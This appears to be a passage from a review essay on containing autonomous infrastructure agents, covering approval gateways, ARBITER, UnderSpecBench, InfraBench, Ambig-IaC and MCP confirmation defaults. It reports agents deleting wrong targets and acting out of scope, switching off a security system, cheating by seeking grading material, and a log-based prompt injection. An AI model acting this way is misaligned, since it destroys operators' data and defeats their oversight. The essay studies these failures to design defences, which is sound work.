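Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, proposes approvals that expire. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a log that the agent reads. The agent therefore has no direct connection to the cluster and sends every tool call to a gateway, which checks the tool and its arguments against written rules. One rule lets an agent change the number of running copies of a service but not reduce it to zero.

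If a call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a human reviewer the requester, the reason, the exact arguments and a dry-run diff, which previews what would change. The gateway ties the approval to a hash of the tool's name and arguments, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the data does. If an engineer approves restarting the checkout service, the agent can't use that approval to restart the payment service, because the hashes won't match.

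The hash ensures that the call that runs is the one the person saw, but it doesn't cover the state of the cluster. A request to delete the namespace `test` has the same hash before and after finance adds its invoices, which is why the expiry matters. The same call can also run twice before the approval expires, unless the gateway records that the approval has been used.

The preview can show the old and new numbers side by side when the agent proposes changing a memory limit. If the agent proposes deleting a namespace, the preview would need to list the databases inside it, which kubectl's client-side dry run does not do.

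Podala Narasimha also varies the agent's freedom by environment:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change for review | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to apply it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

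These autonomy tiers should reduce the number of prompts, because people review fewer harmless changes in development. They also block the most dangerous actions, so preventing those doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But the tiers only work if the labels are right. In the fictional shop, `billing-test` sits in a namespace called `test`, so the agent could delete it with one approval. If someone had labelled it as production, the system would have blocked the deletion.

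A second check, in the cluster itself, applies even if an attacker steals a token and bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha's sample policy prevents agents from deleting two common types of workload, Deployments and StatefulSets, but it does not cover namespaces. If an agent had permission to delete a namespace and did so, Kubernetes would delete the workloads inside under its own account, and the policy would not stop those deletions. The paper describes its policies as illustrative, so an operator would have to extend this one.

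The paper reports no experiments. It works through four scenarios, including one in which a deceptive log entry leads an agent to shut down a service, and argues that several layers would each stop the harm. Working through scenarios is a reasonable way to look for gaps, but it can't show how often the layers would fail. Podala Narasimha also acknowledges that frequent approvals cause fatigue and that rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

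### ARBITER: four permitted actions with fixed limits

Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, restrict what the agent can propose in the first place. ARBITER repairs slow applications on Kubernetes. It monitors a performance target, such as answering 99 per cent of requests within 300 milliseconds, and acts when the application misses it. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, receives a summary of the evidence and proposes one of four actions:

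- add one copy of a service
- increase a service's processor allowance by at most 0.1 of a core
- evict one pod so that it can restart on another machine
- return a service to its previous software image

The planner can only fill in a form, not write its own commands. The form has fixed fields, including the target, the amount and the condition for reversing the change. A validator made of ordinary code checks the form against the permitted actions and limits. Further checks just before the action runs cover the current state of the cluster, such as whether the service can spare a pod. ARBITER takes the namespace from its own configuration, so it does no harm if a language model gives the wrong one.

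Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran 78 recorded outputs from language models through the validator. It allowed 77 and rejected one, a request for three extra copies of a service when the limit was one. It also rejected all 11 inputs that the researchers designed to break the rules. These included `delete_namespace`, a request for 99 copies and forms with missing fields.

The 77 approvals show that the models nearly always stayed within the format and the limits, but not that they chose well. In one test case, a service was slow because another program on the same machine was using up the processor. ARBITER's rule-based planner favored giving the service more processor time, which would not have removed the interference. All three language models chose to move the pod, but only after the researchers fixed a prompt that hadn't described that option. The validator would accept either choice because it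 doesn't check whether an action will solve the problem.

The experiments also don't measure human approval. Each plan waited for approval, but the program that ran the experiments approved every plan that passed the validator, so d in the formula was zero by design. In five live runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the approved actions all targeted the right service, which is evidence about the model's choices and the software around it.

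ARBITER could also run plans without a person's approval if their confidence is above a set level, 0.95 in the deployed system, although the researchers did not test this. But the planner fills in its own confidence score as one of the fields in the form. A wrong plan with too high a score could therefore skip the review, and only the fixed limits would contain the damage.

Those limits are ARBITER's main strength. They reduce L, the loss from a harmful action, whether or not anyone reads the prompt. Paying for an unnecessary extra copy of a service is a smaller loss than deleting a database, which may leave a company without its records. The limits apply to each plan separately, so the harm from a long series of bad plans could still add up, although ARBITER also checks any overall quota set for the namespace.

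ARBITER's restrictions mean it can do far less than KubeIntellect. It has no action for removing a database, so the shop's developer would have to clean up the test databases by hand or give the job to a less restricted agent.

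## UnderSpecBench: whether agents ask before acting on vague instructions

An agent with wider powers than ARBITER has to judge whether "remove the old test databases" is clear enough to act on. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark published in July 2026, measures how often agents act, ask or stop when an instruction is vague. Its 69 operations tasks are based on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. The agent acted more often than it asked in every combination of model and harness its developers tested.

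### One task in 32 wordings

Each task comes in 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about what the user wants done, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of blast radius. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so if an agent does worse on a vaguer wording, it is not because the task itself has become harder.

To illustrate the format with the fictional shop, suppose the correct action is to delete only `search-test`, one of the two idle databases. The clearest wording might be "Delete the database `search-test` in the namespace `test` and leave everything else alone." The vaguest might be "Sort out the leftovers in the cluster," which doesn't identify `search-test`. An agent can still list the three databases, but then it needs to ask which one the developer means.

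When the agent finishes, ordinary code compares the environment before and after. It checks whether the intended change happened and looks for two kinds of violation:

- **Wrong target** means that the agent changed an object it had no authority to change.
- **Overscope** means that it went outside the authorised area, for example into another namespace, or used a broader or more destructive operation than the task needed.

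A run is a **safe success** if the intended change happened without either violation. In the shop, the scoring would work like this:

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Deletes only `search-test` | Safe success |
| Deletes `billing-test` instead | Wrong target |
| Deletes `search-test` and also its backups | Overscope |
| Deletes the whole namespace | Wrong target and overscope |
| Asks which database to delete | No action, counted as a question |

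The two violations often occur together. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the open-source harness OpenCode, 15.8 per cent of runs had a wrong target and 26.0 per cent had overscope, but only 27.9 per cent had at least one of the two.

If nothing changed, a language model reads the agent's last message and classifies it as a question, a refusal or a deferral, such as a plan or a dry run. As a check, a person classified 100 of the messages without seeing the model's labels. The person agreed with the model on 85 and found seven too unclear to classify.

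### How often agents crossed a boundary

The developers tested three models in three harnesses, with all confirmations switched off. In the table, "crossed a boundary" means a wrong target, overscope or both. The fourth column divides the third by the second.

| Harness and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, runs with an action | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
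| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The violation rate was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent across all runs and 55.8 to 67.8 per cent across runs in which the agent acted. The benchmark's abstract incorrectly describes the higher range as a percentage "of runs".

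DeepSeek-v4 crossed a boundary far more often than Haiku overall because it acted on instructions where Haiku stopped. When they did act, the two models crossed boundaries about equally often.

Vagueness about the target had the worst effect. Among runs with an action, safe successes fell from 67.9 per cent with the clearest target to 8.6 per cent with the vaguest, while wrong targets rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent. Some of this fall results from the test's design, since an agent that has to guess among several databases will usually guess wrong. It is more revealing that agents kept guessing, acting in 59.5 per cent of runs with the vaguest target compared with 70.9 per cent with the clearest. Together, these figures imply that the share of all runs that crossed a boundary rose from about 23 to 54 per cent.

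Vagueness about intent did less harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, it lowered the share that succeeded safely from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. If there is only one database the user could mean, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

Agents were almost as likely to act when the blast radius was high (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it was low (65.5 per cent), whereas an experienced administrator would think harder before a broad or irreversible operation. The test has only two levels of blast radius, so a starker contrast might have produced a larger effect.

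The type of system mattered much more. Overscope occurred in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs on seven of the nine types, such as code repositories and release tools. It reached 59.8 per cent on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. The developers attribute these two higher rates to shared controls. Changing a routing rule to repair one service can redirect traffic for others, whereas deleting the wrong branch in a repository affects only that branch. The 77.2 per cent figure suggests a high risk, but it is imprecise because it comes from only three tasks.

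These figures also can't be used for p, the chance that an agent proposes a harmful action in an ordinary task, in the formula for expected loss. Only two of the 32 wordings are at the clearest level for both intent and target, and real users are presumably clear more often than that. Every violation also counts the same in the score, whether the agent deletes a scratch branch or the finance team's invoices.

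### When the agents asked

Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Vaguer intent had a less regular effect: Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2, 33.9 and then 63.1 per cent of runs, but in only 49.6 per cent at the vaguest level. The developers suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, whereas a very vague request gives it nothing specific to ask about. A high blast radius raised Haiku's rate only from 42.0 to 47.1 per cent. It signals danger but doesn't show the agent what information is missing.

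If that explanation is right, an agent might well ask the shop's developer which databases to delete. But if the developer answers "everything in `test`", the target is clear, and the agent has no obvious reason to mention that one of the databases received new entries this morning.

More questions also did not always mean fewer violations. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5 per cent of runs in OpenCode, yet it crossed a boundary about equally often in both (32.6 and 32.2 per cent of runs). Safe successes were about ten percentage points lower in Codex, and deferrals seven points lower. So on balance the extra questions replaced correct actions and harmless dry runs, rather than harmful actions.

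A run in UnderSpecBench also ends when the agent asks a question, since nobody is there to answer. The benchmark can show that an agent stopped to ask, but not whether it would have used the answer correctly.

### Does a built-in question tool explain the difference?

The UnderSpecBench paper suggests that Codex-5.1-mini may have asked more in Codex because that harness has a tool for asking the user questions, and it recommends that companies choose harnesses with such a tool. The documentation of the three harnesses gives little support to this explanation.

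OpenCode also has a built-in tool for this, called `question`, and its documentation lists "clarifying ambiguous instructions" as one of the tool's uses. The tool may still have been missing from the test. Lively Kernel's *OpenCode Question Tool* says that OpenCode provides it only in its app, command-line and desktop versions, and not to programs that run OpenCode without a user interface. The benchmark's developers don't report which of these ways they ran OpenCode.

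Codex may not have had its question dialog available during the benchmark. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, a user complains that the dialog works only in Plan Mode, which the user has to switch on by hand. Outside that mode, Codex can ask only in the ordinary chat. The benchmark ran every agent in fully autonomous mode, so if the tested version worked this way, Codex-5.1-mini asked its many questions without the dialog. It could still get credit for them, because the benchmark counts a question in the agent's last message.

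Haiku's results are a further reason for doubt. Haiku asked only slightly more often in Claude Code, which has a question tool (AskUserQuestion), than in OpenCode (44.5 against 38.3 per cent). Other differences between the harnesses could explain both gaps, such as their standing instructions to the model, or the fact that Codex-5.1-mini comes from the company that makes Codex. Running one model in one harness with the tool on and then off would show whether the tool itself makes a difference.

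The harness seems to affect what agents do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests in settings that contained traps. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production credentials. In three harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, agents did something out of scope in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs. In OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, the range was 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate varied from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the harness.

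The harness is a likely cause of these results, but they don't isolate the effect of OpenHands's questions. OpenHands also differs from the others in other ways, and an agent that stops early has fewer chances to do damage.

The same experiments tested a simpler measure, stating in the request what the agent may touch. With this statement, Claude Code did nothing out of scope in the paired scenarios. When Qu and colleagues removed only the statement, the rate of out-of-scope actions rose to 17.1 per cent. They regard the statement as a flaw in a test because the agent can follow it without working out the limits for itself, but that is why it is useful to a user. An agent can still ignore written limits, as the one at SaaStr did when it carried out the deletion despite repeated written warnings.

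### Newer models ask better when someone is there to answer

UnderSpecBench tested small models and models that have since been superseded, in containers that imitate parts of real systems. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has newer results and, unlike UnderSpecBench, gives the agent a simulated person to ask. It puts three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human()`, and another language model answers as a colleague would. This model gives the missing fact if the question is about one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

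In April 2026, the best models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to ask for it. Every model had a tool for asking questions, and most used it badly. This is stronger evidence than the product documentation against the explanation that agents don't ask because they lack such a tool. OpenAI's models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

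One experiment also shows why an agent should inspect its environment before it asks questions. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, compared with 11 per cent when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss what it would have found by reading, such as this morning's entries in `billing-test`.

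Asking about everything would find more gaps, but it would waste people's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore score questions by combining two shares: precision, the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 8 per cent, which gives a score of only 14.5 per cent. Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3, a model with 32 billion parameters, by rewarding useful questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

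Models have improved a lot since then. The current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. The page doesn't label this column, but the values fit the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. Part of the rise since April must come from a change in the test or the scoring, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24 per cent in the paper and now scores 38.3. But within the current ranking, Fable 5.2 solves twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

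The high scores show that current models can recognise a gap and ask about it, but these models may still guess in ordinary operations work. Scale Labs tells each agent that a knowledgeable person is available and instructs it to ask about anything it can't find out for itself, and the tasks are practically impossible without asking. In ordinary work, an agent may have no such instruction and can often finish the job by guessing. Counting the best of three attempts is also generous, because an agent that deletes the wrong database on its first attempt can't undo the deletion by trying again. It would take a new run of UnderSpecBench to establish how often current models ask unprompted before a deletion.

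*Ask or Assume?* (2026), a paper on vague programming tasks, also suggests that agents can ask selectively. It reports that a system of several cooperating agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Other researchers work on how an agent that has decided to ask can choose the most informative question.

### InfraBench: few flagged commands, but an incomplete audit

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on infrastructure itself. The 12 tasks include removing a crashed node from a database cluster and restoring power to a server. Each agent had full administrator rights and usually about 30 minutes, and no person intervened. The tasks state their objectives, so InfraBench doesn't measure how agents handle vague instructions.

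After the runs, a language model reviewed the logs and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands (0.16 per cent) as dangerous. Of these, 22 were attempts to find or use the benchmark's grading material, which is cheating but doesn't damage the infrastructure. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live data from a database node the agent was supposed to repair. In the other two, agents switched off a security system across a whole group of machines because it was blocking one program.

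Five of more than 16,000 commands were dangerous, but the rate per task is more useful because one command is enough to lose a database. The reviewers flagged something, including the cheating, in 16 of the 515 runs that had logs, or about 3 per cent. Logs were missing for about a fifth of the 648 planned runs. Gao and colleagues caution that the absence of a flag doesn't prove that a run was safe, because they have no full record of what the review examined and cleared.

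Another of their results shows that the flags can miss destructive actions. In one task, the agent must recover data from a damaged SQLite database. Some of the data exists only in the write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes before SQLite copies them into the main database. Just opening the database can make SQLite clear that log. Of the 18 combinations of model and harness, 13 had at least one run with this kind of destructive diagnosis, but the review flagged destructive file commands in only two.

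Agents also left work unfinished. They passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 38.9 per cent of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards, for example by closing the incident record. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so the second figure is weak evidence about agents in general.

The SQLite accident is hard to prevent with either questions or approvals. The instruction was clear, so the agent had no reason to ask what the user wanted. A harness that requires approval only for changes might well treat opening a database as reading and allow it.

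## Ambig-IaC: choosing questions that settle a cloud configuration

A vague request for cloud infrastructure leaves an agent with many questions it could ask. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) developed a method that drafts several configurations the user might mean and asks about the points on which they differ. They tested it on Ambig-IaC, their benchmark of 300 vague requests for Terraform code. Models came closer to the intended configuration when they used the method than when they wrote their own questions unaided. However, another language model played the user, and the tasks involved creating infrastructure, not deleting it.

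### Valid code can describe the wrong infrastructure

An agent that writes ordinary code can usually run it, see a test fail and try again. Running infrastructure code creates real servers and databases, which costs money and may be hard to reverse, so agents rely on checks that don't deploy anything, such as `terraform plan` and `terraform validate`. The latter tests whether the code is well formed and consistent.

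Yang and colleagues ran both checks on the configurations from their experiments. About 90 per cent passed at the first attempt, and 97 to 99 per cent passed after a model saw the error message and made one repair. The rates were about the same for every way of asking questions, although some ways produced configurations much further from what the user wanted. The rates were high partly because the model was instructed to favour code that passes `terraform plan` over complete code.

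Neither check has any information about what the user intended. If the shop asks for "a database for our invoices", a database that has no backups and accepts connections from the whole internet can still be valid Terraform. A person who reads the plan carefully might notice the problem, but the command reports no error.

Other research on generated infrastructure code found the same gap. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeated test deployments made the code deploy more often, but its fit with the user's intent remained far lower than its deployment rate. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) classified the mistakes about intent and found that 28.6 per cent were omissions, including whole missing resources. Another 47.6 per cent mostly involved the wrong kind of resource or the wrong settings.

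Code that passes a syntax check may still fail to deploy. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a well-formed template that fails to deploy because it names an outdated machine image.

### How the method chooses a question

The method represents each configuration as a set of resources, the connections between them and their settings. It then works in a loop:

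1. **Generate.** A language model writes ten candidate configurations. One is its standard answer, and for the other nine it has instructions to vary the services, the connections and the number of resources.
2. **Compare.** Ordinary code lists every resource, connection and setting on which the candidates disagree.
3. **Rank.** The code ranks the disagreements by entropy, which measures how evenly they divide the candidates. It makes a shortlist of up to five, taking resources, connections and settings in turn.
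4. **Ask.** A language model turns the most informative disagreement into a yes/no question, such as whether the infrastructure should include a particular kind of gateway.
5. **Discard.** The code removes the candidates that conflict with the answer.
6. **Repeat.** If fewer than two candidates remain, the model generates new ones from the request and all the answers so far.

The loop ends when the agent has used up its question budget or the candidates no longer differ. The method then returns the best remaining candidate, or generates a final configuration if none remain.

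The entropy of a disagreement is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of candidates in group i. The unit is the bit, which is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. For example, the shop's request for an invoice database might produce these disagreements among ten candidates:

| Question | Yes | No | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the database run on the larger machine? | 5 | 5 | 1 bit |
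| Should scanned invoices go into separate storage? | 8 | 2 | 0.72 bits |
| Should the cloud provider block deletion of the database? | 1 | 9 | 0.47 bits |

For the 5/5 split, the calculation is −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For the 9/1 split, it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47. The first question eliminates five candidates whatever the user answers, while the last would probably eliminate only one.

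Yang and colleagues drop disagreements with an entropy of 0.5 bits or less unless there are no others. With ten candidates, the method can ask about an 8/2 split but normally skips a 9/1 split.

Each answer removed about half of the ten candidates, so two or three questions typically used them up, and most tasks needed three to five rounds of new candidates. Taking the three kinds of disagreement in turn also gave better results at every budget than ranking by entropy alone.

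### Entropy ignores the cost of a mistake

In the example, the method would ask about the size of the machine and skip the question about blocking deletion. Suppose the candidates' shares are a fair estimate of what the shop needs. If the wrong machine wastes $50, guessing the size costs 0.5 × $50 = $25 on average. If going without a needed block on deletion loses the shop $100,000, following the majority costs 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 on average. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why a safeguard should rank questions by expected loss as well as by disagreement.

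*CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions about ordinary code, partly achieves this by using evidence from running the code to find which choices have consequences. Such evidence is much harder to get for infrastructure code, because running it can create servers.

A mistake that all the candidates share is worse, because the method can't detect it. One model writes all ten, so they may all leave out the same protection, leaving no disagreement to ask about. Similarly, if all ten readings of "remove the old test databases" included `billing-test`, the method wouldn't ask about it.

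### The test on 300 requests

Yang and colleagues took their tasks from an existing benchmark that pairs detailed requests with correct Terraform code, then had a language model rewrite each request as a vague goal. One original request was for a routing policy that splits users between two replicas of a main database. In the rewritten version, the user just says that the database is slow for people in other regions and asks for faster reads. Three experts checked 100 of the tasks and rated the rewritten requests more natural than the originals, at 0.78 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

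GPT-4o-mini played the user. It saw the correct configuration, called the reference, and answered each question with yes or no. Each method could ask 5, 10 or 15 questions. Two metrics compared the result with the reference:

- **Structural similarity** is based on how many resources and connections someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn the result into the reference. An identical structure scores 100 per cent.
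- **Exact-match F1** combines precision and recall, as HiL-Bench's score does, but for resources and their settings. A setting counts only if its value is exactly the same.

In the table, "own questions" means that the model wrote its questions directly.

| Model | Questions | Similarity, new method | Similarity, own questions | F1, new method | F1, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 49.0% | 43.1% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
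| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 51.0% | 44.4% | 24.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 54.8% | 46.3% | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 64.7% | 53.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% |

With Claude Opus 4.6, the best competing method, which had the model write ten questions each time and pick one, reached a similarity of 57.7 per cent. The new method also came first on both metrics with the three other models tested. It takes more computing time, at 75 seconds per task with Opus compared with 16 seconds for the model's own questions.

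The choice of model mattered more than the number of questions. Opus with five questions scored about ten points higher on similarity than GPT-4o-mini with 15.

Better questions account for only part of the improvement. The competing methods write a new configuration at the end, whereas the new method returns a candidate that the answers have not ruled out. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues combined their questions with the other methods' final step. With GPT-4o-mini and 15 questions, this combination reached a similarity of 49.1 per cent. The questions therefore contributed about 2.8 points of the 8.5-point advantage over the model's own questions, and the final step contributed the rest. For F1, the questions contributed nearly all of the gain.

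A similarity of 54.8 per cent doesn't mean that 54.8 per cent of the infrastructure was right. The formula is

similarity = 1 − edits / total size

where the total size counts the resources and connections in both configurations. Suppose the reference has three resources and two connections. A result with three entirely wrong resources, connected in the same way, needs three replacements. The total size is ten, so the result scores 70 per cent. The metric is useful for comparing methods, but a high score doesn't show that a configuration is safe to deploy.

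The F1 scores, by contrast, can make a configuration look worse than it is, because a different range of network addresses counts as an error even though it might work just as well. The method can't avoid such errors by asking, because its instructions forbid questions about address ranges.

### Better configurations are not the same as fewer accidents

Yang and colleagues cite the deletion at DataTalks.Club as a reason to resolve ambiguities before acting. But their experiments didn't deploy anything or count harmful actions, so they don't show whether the questions would have prevented that accident. Yang and colleagues also give no value for p in the formula for expected loss. An unnecessary network component and a missing backup both lower the score, although only the missing backup could cause the shop to lose its invoices.

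The simulated user's instructions include a worked example in which the agent asks whether the user needs backup or recovery options for stored images. The correct answer is no, because the reference doesn't contain any. A real user who hadn't mentioned backups might well say yes, so a method can lose points in this test for adding a protection that a real person would want.

The same approach could be adapted to deletions. The candidates would be lists of things to delete, and the agent would ask about anything that appeared on only some of the lists. The method would have to allow questions about names and identifiers, which its instructions forbid, so that the agent could ask whether it may delete `billing-test`. It would also have to inspect what already exists, because it generates candidates only from the request and the answers.

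A wrong answer can also affect everything that follows, because each answer removes candidates and guides the new ones. If a person answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting every answer right is 77 per cent for five questions and 46 per cent for 15. The simulated user also doesn't get tired and can't reply "I don't know". A larger question budget could therefore help less with real people.

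### How much do answers help?

Every method in the main Ambig-IaC comparison asks questions, so the results show which questions work better but not how much asking helps. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) measured this for software repairs. The researchers had a language model turn 500 reports of software problems into vague summaries that left out the important details. Agents then tried to fix each problem with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user who had the full report. Because the agents rarely asked questions unprompted, the researchers required them to ask in the third condition.

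Asking clarifying questions raised the share of problems solved by up to 74 per cent compared with the vague summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full report, while the weakest model reached 54 per cent.

Some models asked better questions than others. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they got nearly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only for what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the user didn't know. The models also didn't always use the answers. For example, Qwen 3 Coder asked where the relevant files were and then searched for them anyway.

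Newer models still do worse when they have to ask for requirements than when they are given them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 programming tasks based on paid freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 per cent without asking the simulated client anything, 49 per cent after asking, and 75 per cent when it had the complete requirements from the start.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the agent misunderstanding the client. When the researchers asked the agent about requirements that the client had fully explained, it got 2.8 to 6.4 per cent of them wrong, depending on which of the nine models was tested. The explanations were unusually good, because a second language model checked every reply before the agent saw it.

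### Simulated users and real ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in customer service, with 451 people and 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8 per cent of the time, partly because they volunteered more information and complained less. Zhou and colleagues caution that this may not carry over to programming.

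Simulation can also make agents look worse. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with real people in the United States on shopping tasks it had failed in all five simulated attempts. But on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with people. Part of both differences is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated attempts at each.

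In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from recordings of real programming sessions. The best one scored only 53.2 out of 100 for how similar its replies were to what the person had written.

The best evidence from real programmers comes from *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026). Aporia asks yes/no questions about the design of a new feature, as Ambig-IaC does for infrastructure, but it also lets the user add a comment. Fourteen people completed one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, both using the same model. Afterwards they described from memory what their code did. With Aporia, 4.7 per cent of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1 per cent with Claude Code. One of these conflicts was a security hole in which the code let unrelated users open the papers under review, although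 the participant believed those users could see nothing.

Aporia also keeps a list of the user's decisions and writes tests for them, so its benefits may not come from the questions alone. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one called some "too detailed" or "too obvious". In earlier trials, too many questions at once had overwhelmed people, so Aporia shows five at a time. The sessions lasted about 90 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still read the questions carefully after months of use.

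In everyday work, people often correct an agent afterwards instead. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real programming sessions, users objected to the agent's output in 45.7 per cent of turns. That can work for code that nobody has deployed yet, but objecting after an agent has deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

Aporia's participants could also answer from their own preferences, because they were designing the feature themselves. But whether `billing-test` holds real invoices is a question of fact, and an agent would do better to ask the finance team.

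## Tool servers and agent applications: whether anyone asks the user

A question or an approval prompt helps only if a program shows it to a person. Many agents now use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, both the user's application and the software that provides the tool can ask for confirmation, but the developers of each often rely on the other to do it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired destructive tools with 25 popular applications and found that 60.7 per cent of the pairs did not enforce human approval by default.

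### Two places to ask

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers an outside service, such as a database or a Kubernetes cluster, to agents as a list of tools. The application the user works in, such as a code editor or a chat window, runs the model and forwards its tool calls to the server. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) contrast MCP with an ordinary software library. A programmer decides where the code calls a library, but with MCP the model determines which tools are called and when, so developers have to add any human check themselves.

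Suppose the fictional shop connects its agent to an MCP server for databases, and the agent calls a tool named `delete_database` on `billing-test`. The application can show the developer a prompt before it forwards the call. If it doesn't, the server can still respond to the call with a question for the developer, a feature known in MCP as elicitation. The application shows the question to the developer, who can accept, decline or dismiss it, and then repeats the call with the answer attached.

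According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server may send the user a question only if the application has declared that it supports such questions. Otherwise the server has to decide without an answer. It also can't detect whether the application has already prompted the user.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends human approval but doesn't require it. It says a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, and reserves "MUST" for requirements. It leaves the design of any approval prompt to the application.

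A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints that don't block anything, and a dishonest server can label a deletion tool as read-only.

### Failing open and failing closed

A safeguard fails open if the action goes ahead when the safeguard can't work, and fails closed if the action stops. MCP requires servers to handle applications that can't process a question, but doesn't specify whether the server should then proceed or refuse.

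The open-source Kubernetes MCP Server lets operators write rules that require confirmation for certain actions, such as deleting any namespace. If an application can't relay the confirmation request to the user, a setting determines what the server does. According to the server's *Configuration Reference*, the default is "allow", so the action proceeds and the server logs a warning.

The shop's operator might write such a rule and test it in the code editor VS Code, which relays the question. A colleague then connects the coding agent Cline to the same server. By default, Cline neither relays a server's questions nor prompts before MCP calls, so the agent can delete the namespace `test` without anyone seeing a request. The rule is still in the configuration file, and only a line in the log shows that it didn't work. Changing the setting to "deny" would have blocked the deletion.

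Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* describes a database server that also runs the tool without confirmation if the application can't ask the user. According to *Approvals and safety*, from the software delivery company Harness (unrelated to the harness around a model), the company's server by default blocks deletions when it can't ask, but lets the agent create, update and execute things. The page's opening promise is broader than this, since it says the server stops an operation when it can't get confirmation. Updates can also overwrite data, and a deployment pipeline can run destructive scripts.

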